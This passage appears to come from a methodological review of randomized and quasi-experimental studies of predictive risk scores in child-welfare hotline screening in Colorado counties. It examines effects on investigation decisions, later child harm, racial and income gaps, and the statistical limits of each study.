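Both changes made the county more likely to investigate a family, and Eiermann and colleagues report no case in which a low score led a team to decide against investigating. Supervision may partly explain this. The county planned to have managers review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to screen out, and one team worried aloud that a supervisor might reverse its decision "because of the score". As in Allegheny, workers had a reason to avoid disagreeing with a high score besides the risk of being wrong about the family.

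### What a small sample can rule out

Eiermann and colleagues also ran a logistic regression of the teams' decisions on the risk score. The estimated coefficient on the score was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They had expected no clear association if workers explained away scores that conflicted with their own judgment, and they take the result as confirmation.

The estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to +0.06. If teams screen in roughly 65% of referrals, each extra point on the score could be associated with anything from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.3 in the chance of an investigation. In Allegheny, Cheng and Chouldechova estimated a rise of 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. The Douglas County result is compatible with both figures, but not with the rise of 1.9 percentage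 points they found after Allegheny repaired its software.

The regression may also rest on far fewer than 207 referrals. In a model like this one, the standard error is roughly

1 / √(n × p(1 − p) × variance of the scores).

Here n is the number of referrals and p is the share that the teams screen in. If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 20, a standard error of 0.04 corresponds to about 80 referrals. With all 207 referrals, the standard error would have been about 0.025.

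Even with a larger sample, the association between score and decision would not measure the score's influence. As in Allegheny, decisions can track the score simply because workers have read the same history that the score is based on. A team could also follow the score in a few close cases and still show almost no association overall. The better test compares the slope β between teams with the score and teams without it. Before the tool existed, the developers found that workers were screening out many of the highest-risk children and screening in many of the lowest-risk, so the link between score and decision may have been weak to begin with.

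The count of two changed decisions is more informative, but it has a wide margin of error too. If 80 to 100 referrals had a score, the teams changed about 2% of their decisions, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.3% or as high as 9%. Even a rate of 2% could be consistent with a strong effect in the few cases where the weighting model predicts one. If one referral in five is a close decision and one score in four is 16 or higher, only four or five of the 80 to 100 referrals would combine a close decision with a high score. Two changes would be a large share of those.

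### New users on camera

The recordings began soon after the county introduced the tool, while workers were still getting used to it. Everyone on the teams had attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted that they had not read the written materials or did not understand the scores. Usually, someone in the room could explain what a score meant. With more experience, workers might have come to trust the score more or to ignore it, so the early data are not a reliable guide to later use.

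The workers also knew about the cameras, and one remarked that the researchers were "watching us". People on camera may follow the official procedure more carefully, discuss a family more thoroughly before opening the score, and feel they have to defend a decision once they have announced it. These effects would make the score look less influential than it usually is. Eiermann and colleagues reply that workers did not know what questions the researchers would ask, and that they chatted freely about their personal lives, which suggests they weren't censoring themselves much.

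A transcript also leaves out anything that workers do not say aloud. A worker who expects a high score may argue for an investigation before the team opens the score, and one who has seen many scores may start paying more attention to family history. Comparing teams with and without the tool could detect both effects, which a comparison of decisions just before and just after the score would miss.

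### The larger trial

Douglas County introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also worked on the transcripts, published the results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without access to the score. Because team members changed daily, each assignment covered one team for one morning, so a caseworker could have the score on Monday but not on Wednesday.

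Teams with the score spent slightly less time on each referral. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), citing an earlier version of the trial's paper, puts the reduction at about 5%. Given the average time per referral in the transcripts, that is about 36 seconds per referral, or three minutes over a meeting with five referrals. Because the times vary so much, a study would need about 1,300 referrals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The transcripts alone cover too few referrals to detect it reliably.

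It's a little surprising that the score saved time, because opening it was an extra step at the end. In the transcripts, workers treated the referral as finished when the score matched their decision, which may have ended some discussions sooner. That would be useful if the decision was right, but harmful if the team needed a few more minutes to notice a mistake. The result shows that a score can shorten a discussion, but testing whether it helps people who are already short of time would require comparing busy mornings with quiet ones.

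The trial also found some effect on decisions. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest workers are more afraid of missing an endangered child than of ordering a needless visit. The two decisions that changed in the transcripts went in the same direction.

Low scores may also deserve less weight than high ones. A high score usually means the family has a long record, while a low score can mean either an uneventful history or no history. Workers in the meetings said that a score of 1 probably reflected the lack of a record. In the weighting model, a score based on little information has a larger error, so a worker should give it less weight. If workers reasoned this way, the one-sided effect partly reflected good judgment.

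The Allegheny review also reports that staff in the trial relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources, as the weighting model predicts. Because the county assigned the score at random, this is stronger evidence than workers' own accounts of when they use the score. It is still not conclusive, because the county did not randomize the quality of the other information. A detailed report from a doctor, for example, may also describe a more clear-cut case, which a team would decide the same way with or without a score.

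### Why later outcomes are hard to read

An effect on decisions matters only if children are better off as a result. Grimon and Mills say the Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, and they attribute this to disruption from the pandemic and the way the county randomized.

Assigning the score to teams rather than families makes the score's effect harder to measure when someone reports the same family twice. Suppose a team without the score screens out the teacher's call in March 2019. The teacher calls again in June, and a team with the score sends an investigator, who finds the child in danger. The family began in the group without the score, but the score may have helped protect the child.

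If this happens often, the two groups become more alike. Suppose 30 of every 100 families in each group return once, half of these go to the other kind of team, and only the latest decision affects the child. The score would then be available for that decision in 85% of one group and 15% of the other. Comparing the original groups would show only 70% of the score's true effect, and the trial would need about twice as many families to detect it. Dropping the families who return would be worse, because they are probably the ones in most danger and whether they return may depend on what the first team decided.

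The pandemic moved the teams' meetings online and made the follow-up period uneven. The model predicts removal over two years, but a family referred at the start of the trial had only about 13 months of follow-up before schools closed in March 2020, and a family referred a year later had about one month. Schools had made 23% of the county's referrals, and teachers who no longer saw children in person had fewer chances to notice problems. A fall in new reports would affect families in both groups, but it would leave fewer recorded outcomes to compare, and a child whose harm at home went unreported would look the same in the agency's records as a child who was safe.

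## The Colorado trial that measured harm to children

The Douglas County trial couldn't show whether a risk score made children safer, partly because a family's score could be available at one referral and not at the next. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in another Colorado county, where they assigned the score to households instead of teams, so a family that was referred again stayed in the same group. They judged the results mainly by hospital records, which screening teams neither write nor see.

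### One assignment for each household

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of the state's largest counties, where 92% of residents are white and the median household income is about 15% above the national average. When someone first reported a family during the trial, the software randomly assigned the household to a score group or a control group. For households in the score group, teams could open the risk score after hearing the allegation read aloud and before they deliberated. For those in the control group, teams opened the same screen, found no score and wrote "No Score" in their notes. Workers knew that the score would be missing for some families at random.

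Teams did not have to use the score. They wrote it down for at least 73% of the children in the score group, and for another 11% they tried to look at it but the system failed to show it. Grimon and Mills compare all children in the score group with all children in the control group, whether or not the team looked. This measures the effect of offering a score, which is probably smaller than the effect of seeing one.

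The main analysis covers 4,681 of the 6,852 children whom the model first scored during the trial. Most of the others had a household member already in the trial, had taken part in the pilot, or had a referral that never reached a regular team. The analysis also excluded 238 children because the organization running the software had overwritten their assignments. Its attempted repair in March 2021 introduced another error, in which the software assigned children with no listed mother individually. If siblings were assigned to different groups, the software moved them all to the score group. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two.

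Grimon and Mills correct for this by adjusting for the number of siblings. After the adjustment, the two groups look similar on many earlier characteristics, including age, previous referrals and previous hospital visits (joint test p = 0.75), so the errors don't seem to have biased the comparison.

### What the hospitals recorded

The hospital records cover emergency room visits and inpatient stays across the state until June 2022. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers have linked to maltreatment. They excluded visits in the first 30 days after a family entered the trial, because an investigation can lead to a child seeing a doctor for a problem that already existed.

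| Kind of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit, such as untreated asthma | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

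They combined the six into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they calculated

z = (child's visits − control average) / control standard deviation,

then averaged the six values of z and rescaled the result so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.

The index was 0.05 SD lower in the score group (p = 0.046), with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to just below zero. Children whom the agency removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 SD higher on the index than other children, a gap about nine times the difference between the trial groups. The 21% fall in injury admissions is less certain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. All six estimates are in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because one hospital visit can count under several headings.

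The researchers listed their hospital outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public record of planned experiments in economics, after the trial ended but before they received the records. This reduced their freedom to pick whichever outcomes looked best. But the registered plan doesn't include a combined index, so they chose its formula later. Among the alternatives they tried, an index with different weights gives p = 0.050, a simple sum of the visits gives 0.051, and counting each visit only once gives 0.100. The direction of the result doesn't depend on the formula, but the p-value is close to the conventional threshold for significance under most versions.

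### A result that rests on a few children

Because all six kinds of visit count equally, a visit of a rare kind can change a child's index a lot. If no child had more than one visit with a maltreatment code, a single such visit would put the child about nine standard deviations above average on that component.

The clearest difference between the groups was among the children with the worst outcomes. About 1.5% of the control group were in the top 1% of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with 0.6% of the score group (p = 0.003). The median child in that top 1% had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. Grimon and Mills did not register this comparison in advance.

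These rates correspond to roughly 31 of the 2,098 control children and 16 of the 2,583 with the score. If these children averaged 5.5 SD above the mean, the difference of 0.9 percentage points would lower the score group's average by 0.009 × 5.5 = 0.05 SD, which is the entire estimated effect. If chance had put ten of the 31 in the score group instead, the two rates would have been equal.

A benefit could plausibly appear among the children in most danger, since the agency most wants to find them. But chance can easily distort an average that depends on so few children. When Grimon and Mills recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, and not how many, the estimated effect was −0.038 with a standard error of 0.032, so the true effect could well be zero.

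Two checks partly support the main result. About 41% of children in each group had some kind of hospital visit, so families in the score group were not simply avoiding hospitals. Children whose teams looked for the score but couldn't see it had about as much later harm as the control group, which is what we would expect if the score itself made the difference. But the estimate for these children is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one.

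The agency's own records show no clear benefit. New referrals fell by an estimated 5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and removals were too rare for the trial to detect even large changes. Grimon and Mills argue that new referrals are a poor measure because they depend on who is watching the family. Referrals from the police, which are more often confirmed, fell by 12.5%, while those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%. This explanation is still a guess, because neither change is distinguishable from zero.

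### Two figures for injuries

The paper's abstract and introduction give a 29% fall in injury admissions, as does another version of the paper, but the main table gives 21%. For the harm index, the introduction gives a fall of 0.06 SD and the table 0.05 SD. Both differences are probably due to which children were included. Those referred near the end of the trial had only a few months to appear in the hospital records, which makes any effect harder to detect. When Grimon and Mills include only the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year, the harm index falls by 0.06 SD, as in the introduction. They had not registered that restriction, so they use the full sample for their main results.

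Other findings changed between drafts. *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, by Grimon and Mills, presented preliminary evidence about workers' decisions halfway through the trial. A later draft reported that the score made workers slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children (p = 0.098). That result disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose referrals went to overflow teams, which did not use the tool.

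The 21% figure is the better one to use because it comes from the full sample and appears in the main table with a margin of error.

### Which families the teams chose

Teams investigated about 30% of children in each group, so the score did not work by prompting more investigations. Grimon and Mills therefore asked whether it changed which families teams investigated.

The trial's main test compares later harm among children whom teams screened out with and without the score. Random assignment makes the two groups of children equally at risk, on average, before the decision. If screened-out children in the score group later suffer less harm, teams with the score must have chosen more of the endangered children for investigation. Harm among screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, but the standard error was 0.033, which gives a p-value of about 0.07.

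This result has a demanding implication. About 70% of children were screened out, so lowering the danger among them by 0.06 SD raises the danger among the investigated 30% by

0.06 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 0.14 SD.

Yet harm across all children fell by 0.05 SD, and the averages imply that harm among the investigated children also fell slightly, by about 0.03 SD. The investigations would have had to prevent all the extra harm these children would otherwise have suffered, and a little more. That is possible, but it would be a large effect for a visit and whatever services follow. Alternatively, chance may have put a few extra badly harmed children in the control group, which would exaggerate both the main result and this test of targeting.

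Investigators, who normally did not know the score, found injuries in 11% of the children they visited from the score group and 6% of those from the control group. This is probably the best evidence that teams chose better with the score, because the injuries came before the visit and someone other than the hospital recorded them.

Hospital visits before the referral show a similar pattern among children who scored 16 to 20. Without the score, the teams chose to investigate children whose index for the previous six months was 0.24 SD lower than that of the children they screened out. With the score, this difference disappeared. The teams could not see medical records, so they must have found these children through other signs of trouble. Grimon and Mills also used a statistical forecast of later harm and found that the children the teams chose to investigate with the score had a predicted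 index about 0.07 SD higher than those they chose without it.

Their evidence linking better targeting to less harm is weaker. They drew a thousand random groups of children from the trial and found that where harm among screened-out children was 1 SD lower, overall harm was about 0.72 SD lower. But screened-out children make up 70% of the sample, so chance differences between the groups would produce almost the same result, about 0.7 SD, even if the score did nothing.

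### Better choices, but not higher scores

Teams that saw the score did not investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it. In the control group, the chance of an investigation barely rose with the score, and seeing the score hardly changed that.

This is hard to explain if the score acts as a second opinion, because that should move decisions towards the score. A better explanation is that the score redirects screeners' attention, which can change their decisions whatever the score is.

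There were also good reasons not to investigate every high-scoring family. The law determines some decisions regardless of the family's history. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers chose families partly by how much a visit would help.

The teams could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, so having the score could save them some time. In the teacher's call about the hungry seven-year-old, the team would know from a score of 16 that the family has a substantial history. The team could then ask who has custody this week, whether the four-year-old brother was also alone, and what has changed since the last report.

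Grimon and Mills formalize this idea. Let V be the variance of true risk across families and N the variance of the noise in what workers perceive. If workers combine what they perceive with the average risk in the best way, the variance of their errors is

V × N / (V + N).

With V = N = 1, this is 0.5, and it falls to 0.33 if the score halves the noise. In a group of families whose risks vary more, with V = 2, it falls further, from 0.67 to 0.40. The model therefore predicts that the score will prevent more harm in such groups. This prediction depends on the assumption that the score reduces noise, which the model can't test.

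The evidence for this comes from the teams' written notes. When teams had the score, the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059), and the share whose notes included words about time rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039). The second increase was among children with medium or higher scores, who usually have more history to put in context. Grimon and Mills also used a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics and tried to predict from the topics whether a team had the score. The AUC was about 0.55, where random guessing gives 0.5, so the discussions changed only a little.

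These results fit the attention explanation but don't establish it. The list of time words includes "prior" and "past" as well as "new" and "now", so the increase doesn't show whether teams paid more attention to the present. Teams may also have mentioned siblings more often because the screen displayed a separate score for each child. In the plan they registered before receiving the notes, the researchers were particularly interested in whether workers became more sensitive to the severity of the allegation, such as signs of an injury, but the published word lists don't measure that.

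The number itself may also have hardly mattered, because seeing any score could have reminded workers to consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The original plan in the AEA RCT Registry had two more groups, in which teams would see an explanation of the main risk factors either with or without the score, but the county agency dropped these groups for practical reasons. Comparing an explanation alone with a score alone might have shown which one directed workers' attention.

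### The referrals where the score helped

If the score saves effort, it should help most when there is a lot to work out. Grimon and Mills tested this with three markers of a complex referral. The marker for uncertainty was a question mark or a word such as "unclear" or "unknown" in the team's notes. A long discussion was one of at least 15 minutes, and a recent hospital visit was one for a potentially maltreatment-related reason in the 180 days before the referral. For each marker, they estimated

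harm = a + b·Score + c·Complex + d·(Score × Complex) + error,

where Score and Complex are each 1 or 0. The effect of offering the score is b for simpler referrals and b + d for complex ones.

| Marker of complexity | Share of children | Effect without the marker (SD) | Effect with the marker (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the notes | 52% | +0.001 | −0.096 |
| Long discussion | 27% | −0.008 | −0.106 |
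| Recent hospital visit | 16% | −0.001 | −0.315 |

By every marker of complexity, almost all of the benefit was among the complex referrals. The difference in benefit between complex and simpler referrals was significant at the 5% level for uncertainty and recent hospital visits, but not quite for long discussions. In the control group, children with uncertainty in their notes went on to suffer 0.088 SD more harm than the others, but that gap disappeared when screeners had the score.

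This is the closest any county study comes to testing whether a score helps unsure workers, and the result is encouraging. The markers also overlap very little, with no correlation above 0.16. But the results for all of them are measured with the same harm index, so they depend on the same few children with extreme outcomes. The registered plan included an analysis by risk score but not one by complexity.

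A team can record uncertainty in its notes even when the decision is easy. It may not know whether a father still drinks, for example, but have no doubt about what to do. One of the notes that Grimon and Mills reproduce contains several question marks, but the team had written at the start that there was no allegation of abuse or neglect, and it screened the family out. More than half of all children are in the uncertain group, so the group must include many whose cases were fairly easy to decide.

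The finding about long discussions also doesn't show that scores help workers under time pressure. A team that spends 20 minutes on a referral has taken the time it wanted, or at least more time than usual, while a team short of time would tend to finish quickly and fall into the other group. The finding could even mean that teams need time to benefit from scores. The score didn't clearly save time either. Discussions averaged about 20 minutes and were about one minute shorter with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

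Another difficulty is that teams wrote their notes and finished their discussions after the score was available, so the score could have affected which referrals counted as complex. Grimon and Mills found that it did not change how often either marker appeared, but it could still have changed which children had them. For example, after seeing the score, teams might have resolved their doubts about some children in danger and raised questions about an equal number who were safe. The uncertain group would then stay the same size but contain fewer children in danger. If the score benefited all children equally, a modest swap of this kind would produce the pattern in the table.

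Hospital visits before the referral avoid this problem, since the score could not have affected them, and this marker has the strongest statistical result. But it describes a child's health and not the difficulty of the decision, and the teams didn't know about the visits. In the control group, children with earlier visits later had 0.55 SD more harm than the others, so there was much more to prevent. Even if the score reduced every child's later hospital visits by the same percentage, these children would show the largest absolute drop.

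### Estimating an algorithm-only rule

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, because that would have been illegal, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result such a rule could have achieved. They ranked the control children by score and imagined investigating the top 30%, the same share that workers investigated. Each child then falls into one of four cells.

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
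|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child does no worse without the visit |
| Workers did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit R from the child's later harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favors the rule, because it lets the rule cancel visits without adding any harm. In the bottom left, the calculation reduces a child's harm by R, but never below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows the true value of R, so the calculation uses a range of values. It is set up so that the rule can't do worse than the workers without the score.

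The rule gains so little because there is a limit to how far harm can fall. Workers' decisions barely followed the score, so the bottom left cell should contain about 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of children. If 40% of them had harm that a visit could reduce, and each visit reduced it by 0.5 SD, average harm across the sample would fall by 0.21 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04 SD. Most of the visits would go to children who wouldn't have appeared in the hospital records even without a visit.

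Teams with the score did better than this best case when R was below 1 SD, which is already about twice the gap between children the agency removed and those it did not. At larger values of R, the two did about equally well. But the difference between the teams and the rule was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

Grimon and Mills conclude that their exercise confirms complementarity, meaning that workers with the score do better than workers alone or the score alone. "Confirms" is too strong, because the teams clearly did better than the rule only if the main estimate of 0.05 SD is about right, and that estimate is uncertain. There is still good reason to favor their conclusion. If investigations help children enough to produce the trial's main result, cancelling the visits that workers chose would do children real harm, and the rule would fall short of its best case.

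Even so, the rule is only one way to use the records. Grimon and Mills also compared the teams that had the score with a hypothetical screener who had perfect foresight and investigated the 30% of children who went on to suffer the most harm. This screener would do better than the teams if a visit reduces harm by more than 0.5 SD, so a much better model could in principle do so too.

### Should the teams have followed high scores more often?

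A county could also keep its workers but push them to investigate the highest scores, as Allegheny does with its default rule. To see whether this would help, Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had screened out. In the control group, these children's later harm was almost 0.6 SD above average, so a rule forcing a visit might have protected some of them. In the score group, it was only about 0.1 SD above. Teams in the score group had not investigated more of the highest-scoring children, but they seem to have picked out the ones in greater danger.

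Once teams had the score, a mandatory visit would therefore have had less harm to prevent. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07) and concerns only one of the twenty scores, so it isn't strong evidence against default rules. But it suggests that researchers should compare such a rule with what workers do when they can see the score, rather than with what they did before they had it.

### Race and income

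The trial included only 170 Black children, 3.6% of the sample, and the agency had no record of race for another 29%. In the control group, Black children were 19 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with the same score.

Most of that gap was among children whose scores were below the median. Without the score, teams investigated about 69% of the Black children in this group and 27% of the others. With the score, they investigated 32% and 30%. Among children with higher scores, the racial gap hardly changed.

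A low score may have reassured teams that would otherwise have overestimated the danger to Black children. But some of the comparisons involve as few as 23 Black children, who may come from only about 14 families, so one decision about one family could move the rate by 7 percentage points. When Grimon and Mills used the full 1 to 20 score, as they had planned, instead of dividing children at the median, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. They found no increase in harm among low-scoring Black children, but the sample was too small to detect one reliably.

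The harm index also became more equal, at least in the point estimates.

| Group compared with other children | Number of children | Gap in harm without the score (SD) | Gap with the score (SD) | p for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 2,977 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

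None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the four together were highly significant, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a software command. They had not planned to compare girls with boys, and added that comparison after finding a gap. The results are weak evidence that the score reduced inequality, and they show no sign that it made inequality worse, which was a common fear.

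The algorithm-only rule, by contrast, would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the score. When workers decided without seeing the score, their decisions showed no clear gap by income after adjusting for it. The rule would probably treat low-income families differently partly because of the model's inputs, which include food stamp records and denials of benefits, according to the AEA RCT Registry. The model therefore has more data on families who apply for help.

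For all four groups, the gap in investigations was closer to zero when workers decided with the score than under the rule, though some of these differences are imprecisely estimated. Cheng and colleagues found the same for race in Allegheny. One reason in the Colorado trial is that the teams' decisions had little relation to the score.

### Large teams and a narrow model

Teams, usually of four to six people, made the decisions in this trial. Teams may use a score better than individuals do, because one member can look up the history while another questions what it means. Grimon and Mills estimate somewhat larger benefits in larger teams, but the differences could be due to chance. The score also narrowed some of the gaps in harm between groups of children more in larger teams. The county didn't choose team sizes at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. The trial can't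 show how well the score would work for a screener deciding alone.

The county agency had also deliberately limited the model to the family's history, which made it unusually narrow. Grimon and Mills argue that this helped, because workers knew that judging the current allegation was their job. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly recalled that the score only summarized history. A model that included the allegation would probably predict removals more accurately, but more of its information would repeat what the team had just heard. Amin and colleagues show that such overlap can leave little room for people and a model to do better together than either does alone. The case for a narrow model rests on this reasoning, because the trial tested only one model and didn't compare it with a broader one.

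## A county where the score was shown only in the morning

Grimon and Mills assigned the score to families at random. In another large western county, a software limitation created a rougher version of the same comparison. The county introduced a risk score on December 16, 2021, but its case management system could display the score only in morning screening sessions, so afternoon teams decided without it.

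Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to assign more of the screened-in referrals to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They report no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and say the effects faded over time. Some of their tables fit this summary poorly, and the county's records did not allow the comparison that their abstract describes.

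### One hour for up to four referrals

A hotline supervisor first passes emergencies to a caseworker or the police and dismisses calls that are clearly not about maltreatment. Supervisors also decide roughly a quarter of hotline calls themselves, because those calls don't meet the state's criteria for team review. The rest go to teams that meet for an hour in the morning or afternoon to review up to four referrals.

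In the morning, the facilitator could open a screen showing the score, a color from green to red, and a category from "very low" to "very high". Managers told facilitators to treat this as one more piece of information and otherwise run the meeting as before. The team could screen the referral out, order a formal "high risk assessment", or choose a "family assessment response", which is less intrusive and requires no formal finding about the allegation.

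These teams had less time for each referral than most of the Allegheny screeners. But Haim and Vaithianathan did not measure how long teams spent on each referral or how many referrals they had each day, so the study can't show whether the score mattered more when teams were hurried.

### Subtracting one difference from another

Morning and afternoon teams may decide differently for reasons unrelated to the score. For example, referrals that arrive in the evening wait for a morning team, and these may involve different problems from those that schools report during the day. A difference-in-differences design allows for this by comparing how much each group's decisions changed.

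Suppose morning teams screened in 50% of referrals before the launch and 45% afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 44% to 43%. The morning rate fell by 5 percentage points and the afternoon rate by 1, so the estimated effect of making the score available, whether or not the team looked at it, is −4 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues used the same method in Allegheny to compare changes for Black and white referrals.

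The method works only if the gap between the sessions would have stayed the same without the score. Any change in the kinds of referrals must have been the same in both sessions, and no other new policy can have affected only one of them. The mix of referrals is some cause for concern because, on less busy days, the county moved a team's unfinished referrals to an afternoon team or to the next day. If these referrals were harder than average, and their number changed after the launch, the estimate would be wrong.

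For the comparison to be valid, the score must also have no effect on afternoon teams. But caseworkers sign up for sessions around their own schedules, so someone who saw scores one morning could still remember what they learned from them when working a later afternoon.

### The missing half of the comparison

The data contain 129,479 records, one for each child on each referral, from October 2020 to September 2023. But the timestamps were unreliable, and the records before the launch don't show which sessions were in the morning, so two of the four averages in the calculation are missing. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge among the study's limitations that this made a difference-in-differences estimate "impossible to implement", although their abstract and methods section present it as the study's design.

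The regressions compare referrals for which the score was available with all other referrals. They use the roughly 22,800 records for which the lead supervisor is known, and the fullest version adjusts for the supervisor, the date, the allegation, the type of caller and the family's characteristics. Because this version adjusts for the date, and nobody had the score before the launch, its estimate depends on comparing morning and afternoon sessions on the same days after the launch. The estimate therefore combines the effect of the score with any lasting difference between the sessions.

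That difference could be large. Among 12,243 records from after the launch, the average score was 11 in both sessions, but morning teams screened in 48% and afternoon teams 37%. Either the score made teams much more likely to investigate, or morning teams had always investigated more. The regressions, which use a different selection of records, suggest that the score slightly reduced investigations overall. Haim and Vaithianathan don't reconcile these results.

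### Which decisions changed

The table shows the estimated effect of making the score available, in percentage points, calculated from the regressions with the fullest adjustments.

| Risk category | Screened in | Formal investigation | Less intrusive track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 | −2.6 |
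| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 |

According to the abstract, teams' screen-in rate for low-risk referrals was about 4 points lower, but the estimate for the lowest-risk category has a standard error of 2.3 points and could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the effect on high-risk referrals was 8.5 points more positive than the effect on very low-risk ones (standard error 3.2). This looks more like a general shift towards the score, which the weighting model predicts, than an effect confined to low-risk families.

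The last column is harder to square with the abstract. Teams with the score used the less intrusive track less often in every category.

The abstract's summary better fits another analysis, in which Haim and Vaithianathan compared 6,845 records according to whether the team actually used the score. After full adjustment, when teams used the score, screen-in rates were about 9 percentage points lower for low-risk and medium-risk referrals and no higher for high-risk ones. Before any adjustment, low-risk referrals were 16 points less likely to get a formal investigation when the score was used, and 2 points more likely to get the less intrusive assessment. After adjustment, they were 1 point less likely to get an investigation and 8 points less likely to get the less intrusive assessment, so the apparent shift toward that assessment disappeared.

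Teams chose whether to use the score, so this comparison is weaker than one based on whether the score was available. A facilitator might open the score more often when a referral is puzzling or when they have time to spare. The result also depends on which records are included. In the 6,845 records, teams that used the score screened in fewer referrals than teams that didn't, but in the 12,243 records they screened in more (46% against 39%).

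The margins of error may also be too narrow. Haim and Vaithianathan say they allowed for similarities between decisions made by the same supervisor or at the same time. But in their simplest comparison of teams that did and didn't use the score, the standard error is 1.2 points, about as small as it could be if all 6,845 records were unrelated. The full data contain about 3.5 records for each referral, and children on the same referral normally share one decision. Counting each referral once would make the standard errors almost twice as large.

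Haim and Vaithianathan also tested whether the colors mattered by comparing referrals just above and below the line between two categories. Most of the lines made no difference. Referrals just over the line from orange to red, the highest category, were screened in and formally investigated more often, which is further evidence against the idea that the tool affected only low-risk referrals. Referrals just over the line from very low to low were screened in less often, the opposite of what a warning should do. With four lines and two outcomes, one or two odd results could easily arise by chance.

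### Why low-risk referrals might respond more

A larger effect at the bottom of the scale is still plausible in this county. Without the score, teams screened in about 46% of very low-risk children and only 34% of very high-risk ones, probably in part because 14% of the records concerned families with an open case, where a caseworker was already involved and a new investigation might add little. The screen-in rate for low-risk referrals therefore had more room to fall than their scores would suggest.

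A low score may also make it easier for a team to defend screening out a family when its members are inclined to do so but worry about missing something. Risk scores mainly affected decisions about low-risk referrals in this county, but not in two others. In Douglas County, the score made teams slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no more likely to screen out low-risk ones. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomized evaluation in Northampton County, also found effects mainly at the highest predicted risk, though supervisors there used the score at a later stage.

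Haim and Vaithianathan describe the drop in low-risk screen-ins as a reduction in false positives, meaning investigations of children who were not in danger. The records can't confirm this, because a low score may mean only that the family has no history with the agency, and the tool doesn't use the current allegation.

Later outcomes don't settle the question either. In one analysis, using the score was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the share of children reported again within 720 days. In another, that share was higher when teams used the score, at 56% against 51%. The first analysis may be misleading because the last referral in the data came only 624 days after the launch, so families referred after the launch seem to have had less time to be reported again than many of those referred before it. Removals within 75 days rose from 0.13% to 0.36% when teams used the score, but these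 rates correspond to only about 10 and 16 records.

### Why an effect might fade

Haim and Vaithianathan say the effects were concentrated in the early months, but they publish no estimates for separate periods. The data could hardly show whether the effects faded by a plausible amount. If the standard error for the whole period is 2.3 points, it would be about 3.3 for each half of the data and about 4.6 for the difference between the halves. The effect would have to shrink by around 9 points for the change to be distinguishable from chance, but the estimated effect on low-risk referrals was only 4 points. The decline in Allegheny's gains was uncertain for similar reasons.

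If the fading is real, it could have different causes. The score may prompt workers to question their habits while it is new, but later they may hear it read out and decide as they would have without it. Or workers may learn which families score low and apply that knowledge without the tool, which would narrow the gap between morning and afternoon by changing the afternoon decisions. The gap alone can't distinguish these causes, as an invented example for low-risk referrals shows.

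| | Screened in, morning | Screened in, afternoon | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 30% | 36% | −6 |
| Later, if workers ignore the score | 35% | 36% | −1 |
| Later, if workers have learned from it | 30% | 31% | −1 |

The tool has stopped working if workers ignore the score, but not if they have learned enough from it that they no longer need to see it.

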